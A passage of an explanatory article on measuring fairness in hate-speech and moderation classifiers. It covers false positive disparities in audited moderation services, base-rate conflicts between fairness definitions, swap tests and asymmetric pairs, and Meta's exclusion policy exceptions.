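A value of 2 means a service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group at twice its usual rate. Values were high for non-Christian religions across the services. But the group with the highest value was sometimes one few people would expect, such as white people in the short texts or men in the film and television summaries.

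A service can have a higher ratio than another and still wrongly flag a smaller share of a group's texts. For men in the newer material, OpenAI's ratio was 5.05, but its overall false positive rate was only about 3%, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the acceptable texts about men. Claude's ratio was lower, at 2.96, but it wrongly flagged about 25% of them. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For the short texts, Proebsting and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Claude and a ratio of 1.97 for texts about white people. These cannot both describe the same pooled texts, because multiplying them gives a false positive rate of 118%.

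Perspective API did best, with no ratio above 1.58. However, its ratios and Google's compare median scores, not error rates. The median acceptable text is usually far from the threshold, so a group can have an ordinary median score and still receive many wrongful flags.

Proebsting and colleagues counted a film or television summary as acceptable if the film or episode was suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. This is a sensible way to get thousands of free labels, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should refuse to summarize a film that teenagers can watch. But in a sample of 50 such false positives from OpenAI's service, 29 involved violence, and a service with a category for violence may have applied its own rule correctly when it flagged a summary of a shooting. If films about men contain more shootings, the make-up of the test set explains part of the gap.

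*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw and Clarifai. It measured demographic parity by comparing how often each service flags comments about a majority group and about everyone else. It did not compare error rates. The differences were largest for sexual orientation, where OpenAI's was 13.2 percentage points.

Part of that difference may be correct. The comments came from a collection published by Borkan and colleagues, in which raters judged 28.4% of comments about gay or lesbian people toxic and 22.8% of those about straight people. A classifier that agreed with every label would show a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Achara and Chhabra used a subset of the comments and grouped them a little differently, but it suggests that the remaining difference is too large to dismiss.

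Google's service came out as the fairest of the four, which seems inconsistent with the table above. This is probably because it flagged a much larger share of all comments than the others did, and a program that flags nearly everything can't treat groups very differently. Google's service has categories for subjects such as health and religion, and Achara and Chhabra counted a high score in any category as a flag. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the differences between groups grew for Google's service and shrank for Perspective API.

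These results describe services as they were in 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI still runs its free moderation service, but with a newer model than the one Hartmann and colleagues or Achara and Chhabra tested. Perspective API is also still running, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February 2026, ahead of its closure. The audits are harder to repeat because most of the companies in Hartmann and colleagues' study did not disclose which model version they were running.

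### When the group is the writer's

All three audits sort texts by the people they mention. A service could have equal error rates across those groups and still treat some writers worse than others. The best evidence of this concerns dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) supports Sap and colleagues' finding about tweets in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets, and all five tended to flag African American English more often than Standard American English.

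Swapping group terms cannot detect higher error rates for speakers of a dialect, and the audits offer only limited evidence of them. Hartmann and colleagues found that dialect was among the causes of 1% to 7% of the false positives they reviewed, depending on the service. These figures are shares of the mistakes in datasets about hate speech, so they do not show how often a dialect's speakers have ordinary posts flagged.

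Even with a sample of ordinary posts in each dialect, a classifier's measured error rate would depend on what raters were told when they labeled the posts. Sap and colleagues found that raters were significantly less likely to call the same tweets in African American English offensive when they were told the dialect.

### Whose labels count as the truth

Biased labels can reverse the test's result. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts in each dialect, and 100 in each are actually abusive. The raters recognize all the abuse, but they also mark 90 harmless posts in African American English as abusive.

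A classifier that copies the raters has a measured error rate of zero in both dialects, so it appears fair. But it actually flags 90 of the 900 harmless posts in African American English, or 10%, and none in Standard American English. A classifier that judged every post correctly would appear to miss 90 of the 190 posts labeled abusive in African American English, for a measured false negative rate of 47% in that dialect and zero in the other. A company that relied on these figures would reject the more accurate classifier as unfair.

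Using several raters reduces careless mistakes but not a bias that the raters share. Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which at least three raters agreed, which also removes many of the disputed posts where groups of readers are most likely to differ. Even so, when two of the researchers reviewed the services' apparent mistakes, they disagreed with some of the labels. They judged 2% to 13% of the reviewed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the reviewed false negatives to be harmless. They were unsure about many others.

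Some comments may have no neutral label. *Like Trainer, Like Bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) found that men and women labeled offensive comments differently. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment, telling a language model to judge hate speech as a member of the targeted group changed its error rates. A classifier might therefore have equal error rates when measured against men's labels but unequal ones when measured against women's. There is a good argument for giving women's judgment more weight on insults aimed at women, since missed insults hurt them. But the platform has to decide whose sense of offense the rule should protect before anyone can count mistakes.

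## How different base rates set the definitions against each other

A filter can treat two groups alike and still make more mistakes on one of them, even when everyone accepts the labels. Posts about one group may be harder to judge, or more of them may break the rule. These causes lead to different conflicts, which three invented examples with groups A and B help to distinguish.

### Equal treatment, unequal errors

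Suppose a filter ignores group terms. It never flags acceptable posts in plain language, but it flags 20% of acceptable posts in heated language. A forum has 1,000 acceptable posts about each group, and people argue more fiercely about group A.

| | Acceptable posts | Of these, heated | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2% |

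The swap gap is zero because replacing "A" with "B" never changes a score. But the filter wrongly flags acceptable posts about A five times as often as acceptable posts about B.

To bring the rate for A down to 2%, the operator can wrongly flag only 20 of the 500 heated posts about A, or 4%. The filter still flags 20% of the heated posts about B. If the heated posts are otherwise alike, the filter now flags 16% of them only when they mention B, so it fails the swap test. To raise the rate for B to 10% instead, the operator would have to flag all 100 heated posts about B.

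A more accurate filter narrows the gap. If it wrongly flagged 2% of heated posts instead of 20%, the false positive rates would be 1% for A and 0.2% for B. The difference would be only 0.8 percentage points, though the rate for A would still be five times as high.

A defender of the filter could reply that heated posts should be compared only with other heated posts, and that the filter wrongly flags 20% of those in each group. Chouldechova made a similar comparison in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) for COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of committing another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge lowered that ratio to 1.72, so differences between the cases explained only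 part of the gap.

Such an adjustment can also hide a harm. Suppose members of A write angrily because other people mistreat them. A filter that removes too many angry posts will then silence members of A more often, and comparing only heated posts won't show this.

### Equal errors, unequal treatment

Conversely, a classifier can have equal error rates across groups and still fail when identities are swapped. Garg and colleagues consider two group terms that never occur in the same contexts. If every post on a forum that mentions A is about cooking and every post that mentions B is about football, a classifier could judge all of these posts correctly, with zero errors for both groups, and still get every swapped version wrong. The forum's own posts wouldn't reveal this, since none of them mentions A with football or B with cooking.

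The fault would start to matter when A's team qualified for a tournament and people began discussing it. Complete separation is unlikely on a real forum, but rare combinations are enough to cause a weaker version of the problem. If 1% of the acceptable posts about A concern football and the classifier flags all of them, the false positive rate for A rises by only one percentage point. A swap test on football posts would reveal the fault. It might also reveal faults that appear only in sentences nobody will ever write, and the test alone does not show which faults will affect users.

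### One phrase, two base rates

In the next example, the two definitions agree, and satisfying either one makes the filter less accurate. Suppose an ambiguous phrase appears 300 times in posts about A and 100 times in posts about B. Of these uses, 270 are hateful in the posts about A and 20 in the posts about B. The filter can use only the phrase and the group term to tell hateful uses from acceptable ones.

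| Policy | Mistakes on A | Mistakes on B | Total | Swap test | Equal error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag every use | 30 acceptable posts flagged | 80 acceptable posts flagged | 110 | Passes | Yes |
| Flag only uses about A | 30 acceptable posts flagged | 20 hateful posts missed | 50 | Fails | No |
| Flag no uses | 270 hateful posts missed | 20 hateful posts missed | 290 | Passes | Yes |

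Flagging every use gives both groups a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. Flagging only the uses about A gives A those same rates and gives B the reverse. The filter can't separate hateful from acceptable uses, so even with random flagging, its error rates are equal only if it flags the same share of uses for both groups. The most accurate way to do that is to flag them all. Satisfying either definition of fairness therefore adds at least 60 mistakes.

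Whether those 60 mistakes matter depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For posts about B, the choice is between removing 80 acceptable posts and missing 20 hateful ones. A platform that considers a missed hateful post more than four times as bad as a wrongly removed post would flag every use anyway and satisfy both definitions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, would favor the policy that makes fewer mistakes. They describe a similar pattern in COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who ignored sex would overestimate the danger from women and might detain them unnecessarily, so Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness can require taking sex into account. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for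 this reason. By the same reasoning, a filter that ignored the group term would be unfair to people who use the phrase innocently about B.

But the 30 people who use it innocently about A also have a complaint. The filter removes their posts because other people use the same words hatefully, while the same post about B stays up. Early toxicity models flagged harmless posts containing "gay" for the same reason. The best solution is a filter that takes into account enough of the conversation to distinguish innocent uses from hateful ones.

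### Equal precision, unequal false positives

Now suppose the filter does read the conversation and has the same precision and recall for both groups. Its precision is 80%, so four out of five flagged posts are hateful. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it catches, is also 80%, so its false negative rate is 20%. But 30% of the posts about A are hateful, compared with 5% of the posts about B.

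| Per 1,000 posts | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 300 | 50 |
| Hateful posts caught | 240 | 40 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 60 | 10 |
| All acceptable posts | 700 | 950 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 1.1% |

The false positive rate is about eight times as high for A, and no engineer could have prevented this while keeping the other figures equal. Chouldechova gives the general relation. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Out of N posts, pN are hateful, and the filter catches (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, which is one wrong flag for every four correct ones when precision is 80%. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N acceptable posts gives

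FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for A and 0.053 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1% for B. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the filter never flags a post wrongly.

The base rates in Borkan and colleagues' dataset (28.4% for comments about gay or lesbian people, 8.0% overall) would produce a similar gap. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on both sets would wrongly flag 7.9% of acceptable comments about gay or lesbian people and 1.7% of acceptable comments overall.

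Chouldechova derived the relation to explain a public dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had called the program biased because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the ratings could not have both equal precision and equal error rates.

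She lists three ways to set the rates, each of which gives up one kind of equality. For the invented filter, they work out as follows:

- **Give up equal false positive rates.** This is the filter as it stands, with rates of 8.6% and 1.1%.
- **Give up equal false negative rates.** Keeping precision at 80% and lowering the false positive rate for A to 1.1% would mean catching only about 10% of the abuse of A.
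- **Give up equal precision.** Raising the false positive rate for B to 8.6%, with recall still at 80%, would lower the precision for B to 33%, so two out of three flagged posts about B would be acceptable.

Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases, because unequal error rates mean harsher penalties for one group's members. In moderation, writers of acceptable posts have the same reason to give it up. A human moderator who reviews the flagged posts might prefer to keep it, since most of the flags about B would then be mistaken and waste the moderator's time.

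### What the calibration theorem adds

An operator might hope to avoid the conflict by publishing scores and leaving the threshold to others. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is already there in the scores. They considered three requirements:

- **Calibration**: of the posts with a given score, that share breaks the rule in every group. Among posts that score 0.7, for example, 70% of those about A and 70% of those about B are hateful.
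- **Balance for acceptable posts**: acceptable posts have the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for rule-breaking posts**: rule-breaking posts have the same average score in every group.

The two balance requirements extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that all three requirements can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict the labels perfectly.

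The proof is short. Take a group with base rate p, and let x be the average score of its acceptable posts and y the average score of its rule-breaking posts. Calibration makes the average score of all the group's posts equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance means that acceptable posts have the same average score, x, in both groups, and hateful posts have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, group A's base rate of 30% requires x = 0.429 × (1 − y), and group B's base rate of 5% requires x = 0.053 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if hateful posts average 0.8 in both groups, acceptable posts have to average 0.086 in A and 0.011 in B.

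The result applies to any way of producing scores, so replacing the filter with moderators who estimate probabilities would not avoid it. No method can even come close to meeting all three requirements unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. More accurate classifiers reduce the conflict. For example, if hateful posts in both groups have an average score of 0.99, the average scores for acceptable posts need to differ between the groups by only 0.004.

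Dropping calibration removes the contradiction but makes the scores harder to use. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% risk for posts about A and a 30% risk for posts about B, a moderator who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently.

Calibration can also conflict with the swap test. For the ambiguous phrase, calibrated scores are 0.9 with A and 0.2 with B, so swapping the group term changes the score by 0.7. A filter that ignored the term would give all 400 posts a score of 0.725, which is correct on average but too low for posts with A and too high for posts with B.

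Calibration doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. In the earlier example, a filter that scored every post about A at 0.3 and every post about B at 0.05 would be calibrated. With a threshold of 0.2, it would flag every post about A. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scores to redlining, in which banks refused loans to creditworthy Black applicants because of the neighborhoods they lived in. Barocas and colleagues conclude that none of the main statistical definitions is enough to show that a system is fair.

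### Does a higher error rate show bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates on more basic grounds. They define risk as the probability of the bad outcome given everything the decision-maker can observe, which in moderation is the probability that a post breaks the rule given the information available to the filter. Suppose a filter calculates every post's risk exactly and flags all posts above the same threshold. The false positive rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how many of each group's posts fall just above the threshold, far above it or far below it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

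The false positive rate can be misleading for the filter that overreacts to heated language. Suppose people write 1,000 new acceptable posts about A, none of them heated. The false positive rate for A falls from 10% to 5%, although the filter has not changed and still wrongly flags posts by the same 100 people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also reject Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates push companies to collect better data. In the COMPAS data, their risk estimates ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then blurred the estimates for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This is a strong argument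 against equalizing false positive rates alone. It is weaker against equalized odds, which also requires equal false negative rates, because blurred scores miss more of the people who reoffend.

They recommend estimating each case's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For example, if removing an acceptable post is three times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, a platform should flag posts with at least a 75% risk of being hateful. In their COMPAS example, the best threshold for both groups was 25%, but equalizing false positive rates would mean detaining white defendants with a risk above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper swaps these two thresholds, but its discussion makes the intended order clear.) Judges would then detain some white defendants needlessly and release more high-risk Black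 defendants, which would increase crime in Black communities.

That last step relies on most crime happening within communities, so that both kinds of mistake harm the same people. In moderation, they often harm different people. Abuse of A may come mainly from people outside A, so leaving it up harms A, while removing acceptable posts harms someone else. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm can justify different thresholds, so their approach does not always lead to a single threshold for every group.

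In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to definitions that limit the effect of group membership on decisions, which include the swap test. They argue that policies designed to satisfy either kind of definition are typically worse than some available alternative, whichever of the competing goals a decision-maker cares about most. They mention that Idaho lawmakers nonetheless considered a bill in 2019 that would have required equal error rates from programs that assess defendants before trial, but it did not pass.

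### Is the base rate real?

The argument about risk assumes that the labels are correct. A platform that blames its high false positive rate for A on a high base rate has to show that posts about A really do break the rule more often, because the base rate it measured may come from biased raters or uneven reporting.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and 200 in each set are plainly abusive. Users report 150 of the abusive posts about A but only 50 of those about B, perhaps because A has more members on the forum. The platform counts a post as hateful only if someone reported it, so it measures base rates of 15% for A and 5% for B, although the true rate is 20% for both. A filter trained on these labels will give an abusive post a 75% chance of counting as hateful if it is about A, and a 25% chance if it is about B. With a single threshold of 50%, it flags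 all the abuse of A and none of the abuse of B.

This filter is calibrated to its labels and uses one threshold for everyone, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend. It still fails the swap test, and its measured false negative rates are zero for A and 100% for B. In the platform's data, this case looks the same as that of the ambiguous phrase, which really was hateful more often when people used it about A. The failed tests show that the filter depends on the group term, but neither they nor the accuracy figures show whether that dependence reflects a real difference or a difference in reporting.

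Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Chouldechova acknowledges a similar problem with COMPAS. In the statistics she cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes, so some defendants who appear not to have reoffended probably did. A platform can do more about biased labels than a court can, because it can have raters label a random sample of posts, including those that nobody reported. This removes the effect of uneven reporting, but not any bias the raters share.

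Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's judgments of fairness also depend on where a difference comes from. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people rated imaginary cancer-detection programs for two unnamed races. When participants saw no difference between the races, or had no information about one, they preferred programs that were equally accurate for both. When they learned that models trained on each race separately had reached different accuracies, such as 88% and 78%, they often thought it fairer for the final program to keep the difference.

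Tong and colleagues report that participants accepted a difference less readily when it seemed to come from unbalanced data, though the paper's abstract suggests the opposite. The participants were recruited from an engineering department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and the questions were about medical accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence of what forum users would accept from moderators.

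### When the definitions agree

A filter that passes the swap test may also have equal error rates, depending on how the posts and labels were produced. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which passing the test implies equal error rates. Their version of the test is stricter than replacing a word because, as in Kusner and colleagues' definition, it also changes everything else in the text that depends on the group.

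If the label records something that shaped the text, such as whether the writer meant to insult someone, a filter that passes this strict test will have equal error rates. Such a filter uses only the features of the text that the group does not affect, and those features are equally common in both groups among writers with the same intention.

In most moderation data, however, the label records how raters reacted to the text. The result then depends on why the group and the label are linked in the data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe three possible reasons and match each to a statistical definition. In terms of moderation, they are:

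| Why the group and the label are linked | What a filter that passes the strict test will have |
| --- | --- |
| Raters judge similar posts about one group more harshly | Equal shares of posts flagged |
| Posts enter the dataset at rates that depend on their group and label | Equal error rates |
| Posts enter the dataset at rates that depend on their group and wording | Calibrated scores |

Suppose a forum has 900 acceptable posts and 100 hateful posts about each of two groups, A and B, written in the same mix of styles. A researcher builds a dataset from these posts but removes a random two-thirds of the acceptable posts about A, so the base rate of hateful posts is 25% for A and 10% for B. A filter ignores the group, wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts and catches 80% of hateful ones. Its error rates are the same for both groups, because removing posts at random doesn't change those percentages,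 but its precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) is 84% for A and 64% for B.

So different base rates alone make equal error rates conflict with equal precision and calibration, but not with the swap test. The swap test and equal error rates conflict when the acceptable posts about one group are harder to judge, as with the heated posts about A, or when the hateful ones are. If heated posts are equally likely to be hateful whichever group they mention, that example belongs in the last row of the table, where calibration is the matching definition. The match holds for scores that express the full probability, but once a threshold turns scores into verdicts, precision can differ between groups, as Chouldechova points out.

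Anthis and Veitch also show that biased data can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. They simulated a protected group in a dataset of adults' incomes and left out some of the group's members depending on their label. A predictor designed to be unaffected by group membership was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the full data (86.6% against 85.7%). If the link between the ambiguous phrase and hatred of A came from how the posts were collected, the 60 extra mistakes might likewise disappear on a representative sample.

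These results depend on strong assumptions. Veitch and colleagues stress that, under the right conditions, a filter must have equal error rates to pass their test, but equal error rates do not prove that it passes. Anthis and Veitch show that each property implies the other by assuming that no two influences cancel out exactly. A company that adjusts its thresholds until the error rates are equal creates such a cancellation on purpose, so its equal error rates are not evidence that its filter would pass a swap test.

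Anthis and Veitch also assume that the link between group and label is "purely spurious", meaning that the group itself does not affect whether a post breaks the rule. That assumption fails whenever changing the group term turns an acceptable sentence into an insult.

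## When the same swap changes the meaning: women in meetings and women in bathrooms

Suppose a platform bans calls to exclude people because of their sex. "Keep women out of the meeting" and "Keep men out of the meeting" both break the rule. A classifier that flags only one of them treats the sexes differently for no good reason, and a swap test will detect this.

"Keep men out of the women's bathroom" has nearly the same wording, but it states a rule that many public buildings follow. Replacing only "men" gives "Keep women out of the women's bathroom". A reader might take that as a mistake, a joke or a demand to deny women a bathroom, so there is no reason to expect it to get the same score. Swapping both terms gives "Keep women out of the men's bathroom", which is another ordinary rule.

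| Original | Change | New version | Same verdict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep women out of the meeting | "women" to "men" | Keep men out of the meeting | Yes |
| Keep men out of the women's bathroom | "men" to "women" | Keep women out of the women's bathroom | No |
| Keep men out of the women's bathroom | Exchange both terms | Keep women out of the men's bathroom | Yes |
| Keep men out of the women's bathroom | "men" to "Muslims" | Keep Muslims out of the women's bathroom | No |

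Garg and colleagues exchange two terms wherever they occur, so their method would produce the third row, provided the program recognizes "women's" as a form of "women". This works only when the sentence names both groups with words on the tester's list. "Keep men out of the locker room where my daughter changes" becomes "Keep women out of the locker room where my daughter changes", because only the word "daughter" indicates the second group, and the exchange leaves it unchanged. No exchange helps with the last row. Public bathrooms commonly separate people by sex but not by religion, so the sentence about Muslims is an attack.

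Even the first row depends on facts outside the sentence. If the meeting is for male survivors of abuse, "Keep women out of the meeting" is a reasonable request, while "Keep men out of the meeting" would exclude the people the meeting is for.

### A request for photographs

Chat models face a related problem. A user who asks how to photograph women in a meeting probably wants advice about lighting, but one who asks how to photograph women in a bathroom may be planning to hide a camera. The second request could also come from someone making an advertisement for taps.

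Replacing "women" with "men" doesn't change what this request means, and secretly photographing men in a bathroom is just as wrong. But the sex of the people may change how likely the user is to intend it. Suppose the following shares of requests come from people planning secret pictures (the numbers are invented):

| | In a meeting | In a bathroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1% | 60% |
| Men | 0.5% | 30% |

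A model that refuses whenever the risk is above 50% will refuse only the request about women in a bathroom, so it fails the swap test. If it refuses above 20% instead, it treats the two bathroom requests alike, but 70% of the requests about men that it refuses have a harmless purpose. A better model would check whether the people in the pictures consented to them. Consent matters far more than sex, and once the model has that information, the swap should make no difference.

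No fixed rule about the word "women" gets all these cases right. Flagging every call to keep women out would wrongly flag the sentence about the men's bathroom. Always giving the "women" and "men" versions the same verdict would fail for the women's bathroom, and refusing to help photograph women would wrongly block the request about the meeting. A system has to consider the place and purpose as well as the group. Researchers who study chat models call this ability difference awareness.

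### How Meta words the exception

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes this distinction in its rules. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy bans calls to exclude people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex and gender identity. The ban covers general calls such as "No X allowed!" and calls to deny people access to physical or online spaces. The current policy exempts "sex or gender-based exclusion from spaces commonly limited by sex or gender", and its examples include restrooms, sports leagues and support groups.

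So Meta bans the two sentences about an ordinary meeting and the one about Muslims, but allows "Keep men out of the women's bathroom". Read literally, the exception also allows "Keep women out of the women's bathroom", since that also excludes people from a restroom by sex. Meta presumably didn't have this sentence in mind, but it shows that a swap can change a sentence's meaning without changing whether the rule allows it. Whether a pair is asymmetric therefore depends on the rule as well as the words.

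Meta's policy bans calls to keep a group out of the labor market, but it allows arguments for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender. It therefore allows "Women should not be teachers" but bans "Women should not be doctors" and "Muslims should not be teachers." It allows the same argument about gay teachers only when the writer bases it on religious beliefs.

Meta published most of the exception for single-sex spaces only on 7 January 2025. Before that, the published policy exempted only health and support groups. Reviewers had unpublished guidance to allow calls for exclusion from sports, and Meta's internal teams could allow calls for exclusion from bathrooms if someone escalated the post to them. An outside auditor using the published rules would have labeled "Keep men out of the women's bathroom" a violation and counted it as missed hate speech if a classifier allowed it.

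This history comes from *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. The case concerned two posts from the United States. In one, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom, and the caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race, and the caption names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Meta left both posts up.

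The whole Board agreed that neither post breaks the current Hateful Conduct policy, but its members disagreed about the older version. The majority found no call for exclusion, because nobody in the first video tells the woman to leave and the second post does not demand that the athlete be disqualified. A minority thought the captions made the intention to exclude clear by treating both the woman and the athlete as deluded males.

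The members also disagreed about harm. The majority did not think violence or discrimination was likely or imminent, and wanted a high threshold for removing speech on a matter of public debate. The minority cited the account's large following, its links to earlier harassment, and figures showing that anti-LGBTQIA+ bias motivated more than 20% of American hate crimes in 2023. They concluded that the posts contributed to an imminent risk and that Meta should remove them.

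A swap test could not have settled this case, because it works only when everyone agrees which group term applies to a person. Two people can accept the rule "Keep men out of the women's bathroom" and still disagree about whether it excludes a transgender woman, because they disagree about which term applies to her. Meta's exception covers exclusion by sex or by gender, so its reviewers can leave such posts up without taking a position on that question.

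The majority welcomed the publication of the exceptions. The Oversight Board also asked Meta to study how the January changes affect LGBTQIA+ people, and to drop the word "transgenderism" from the policy because it suggests an ideology. Meta's page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), last updated in June 2025, lists both requests as still under assessment, and the word remains in the policy. According to the page, Meta would have kept both posts up as newsworthy even if they had contained a call for exclusion, so the wording of the exception did not decide the outcome.

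Meta's director of content policy told an Australian inquiry that the January changes were meant to let users debate subjects such as immigration, gender and sexuality, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. The 79% drop in removals doesn't show how much more speech the new exceptions allowed, because Meta also cut back its automatic detection of less serious violations.

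### Where asymmetric pairs come from

Garg and colleagues named the problem of asymmetric pairs, in which a text and its swapped version should not get the same verdict. Their first example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" that way, so the swap changes the meaning, as it does with the women's bathroom.

Slurs cause the same difficulty. HateCheck, a widely used set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, has 553 templates that name a group. Wang and Song (2026) found in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that only 421 exist in identical form for all seven groups. Most of the other 132 involve slurs that a group has reclaimed, or words that look like slurs but have a harmless meaning. Such sentences often have no counterpart for another group.

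In other pairs, the words keep their meaning but the sentence relies on a stereotype about one group. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a post that calls a Muslim a terrorist because of his religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" produces an accusation that people seldom make. Meta's policy names some of these stereotypes, including the claim that Jewish people control financial institutions. It does not name the claim that Methodists control the banks, which would puzzle most readers.

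The third source is unequal harm. "Gay people are disgusting" and "Men are disgusting" make the same claim, and neither depends on a special meaning or a stereotype. Someone who wants different verdicts has to argue that the first does more harm because gay people are more vulnerable. Unequal harm is harder to establish than the other two sources because asking readers what the sentences mean doesn't show how much harm they do.

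Garg and colleagues avoided most asymmetric pairs by measuring the swap gap separately on comments that raters had labeled non-toxic and focusing on those. Changing the group in a harmless comment seldom turns it into an attack, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. When they trained a classifier to ignore group terms, 27 of the 83 toxic comments it newly missed had an asymmetric pair. They note that a harmless comment about "black power" can still become toxic when the swap produces "white power", a white supremacist slogan.

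### Choosing the pairs with a language model

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to find asymmetric pairs automatically. Their idea was that if a swap produces a sentence people would hardly ever write, it has probably changed the meaning. They replaced the group term in each post with others from a list of 77, and used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to estimate how likely each version was. Write P(x) for the likelihood of the original and P(x′) for that of a swapped version. During training, they required similar scores only for swaps where

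P(x′) ≥ P(x)

"Keep men out of the women's bathroom" is presumably far more likely than "Keep women out of the women's bathroom". If the first sentence is in the training data, the method discards the swap, so the classifier can score the two differently, as it should.

But the condition works in only one direction. If someone has posted the second sentence, the first is a more likely version of it, so the method keeps the pair and pushes their scores together. Whether the two sentences count as asymmetric therefore depends on which one is in the data. With the meeting sentences, the method can instead drop a comparison that the classifier ought to pass. This happens if a post contains "Keep women out of the meeting" and GPT-2 assigns that sentence even a slightly higher probability than the version about men.

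Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tested the method on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, and two swap gaps. The researchers calculated the gaps from the classifier's raw outputs, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

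| Training | F1 | Gap on neutral templates | Gap on stereotyped sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Similar scores for every swap of a non-hateful post | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Similar scores only for swaps GPT-2 finds at least as likely | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The selective method more than halved the gap on neutral templates without making the classifier worse at detecting hate. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0. False positive rates on New York Times sentences also became more similar across group terms, so the classifier moved closer to equal error rates.

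The method was meant to let a classifier treat stereotyped sentences differently from their swapped versions, but the last column shows that the gap on those sentences shrank by 66%, compared with 56% on the neutral templates. In their 2020 paper, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a fair classifier to show a larger gap on stereotyped sentences. They found a very small one, which they attributed partly to stereotypes not always being hateful. In the 2021 paper, they counted a small gap on such sentences as a success. The results show that the method makes scores more equal with little downside, but not that the classifier learned when to score swapped sentences differently.

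Human judgments only partly supported GPT-2's likelihood estimates. Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, were shown posts with the group term removed. GPT-2 had ranked the original term as the most likely in each post, and the annotators picked it from four options in 75% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. When they chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, their choice matched GPT-2's ranking only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

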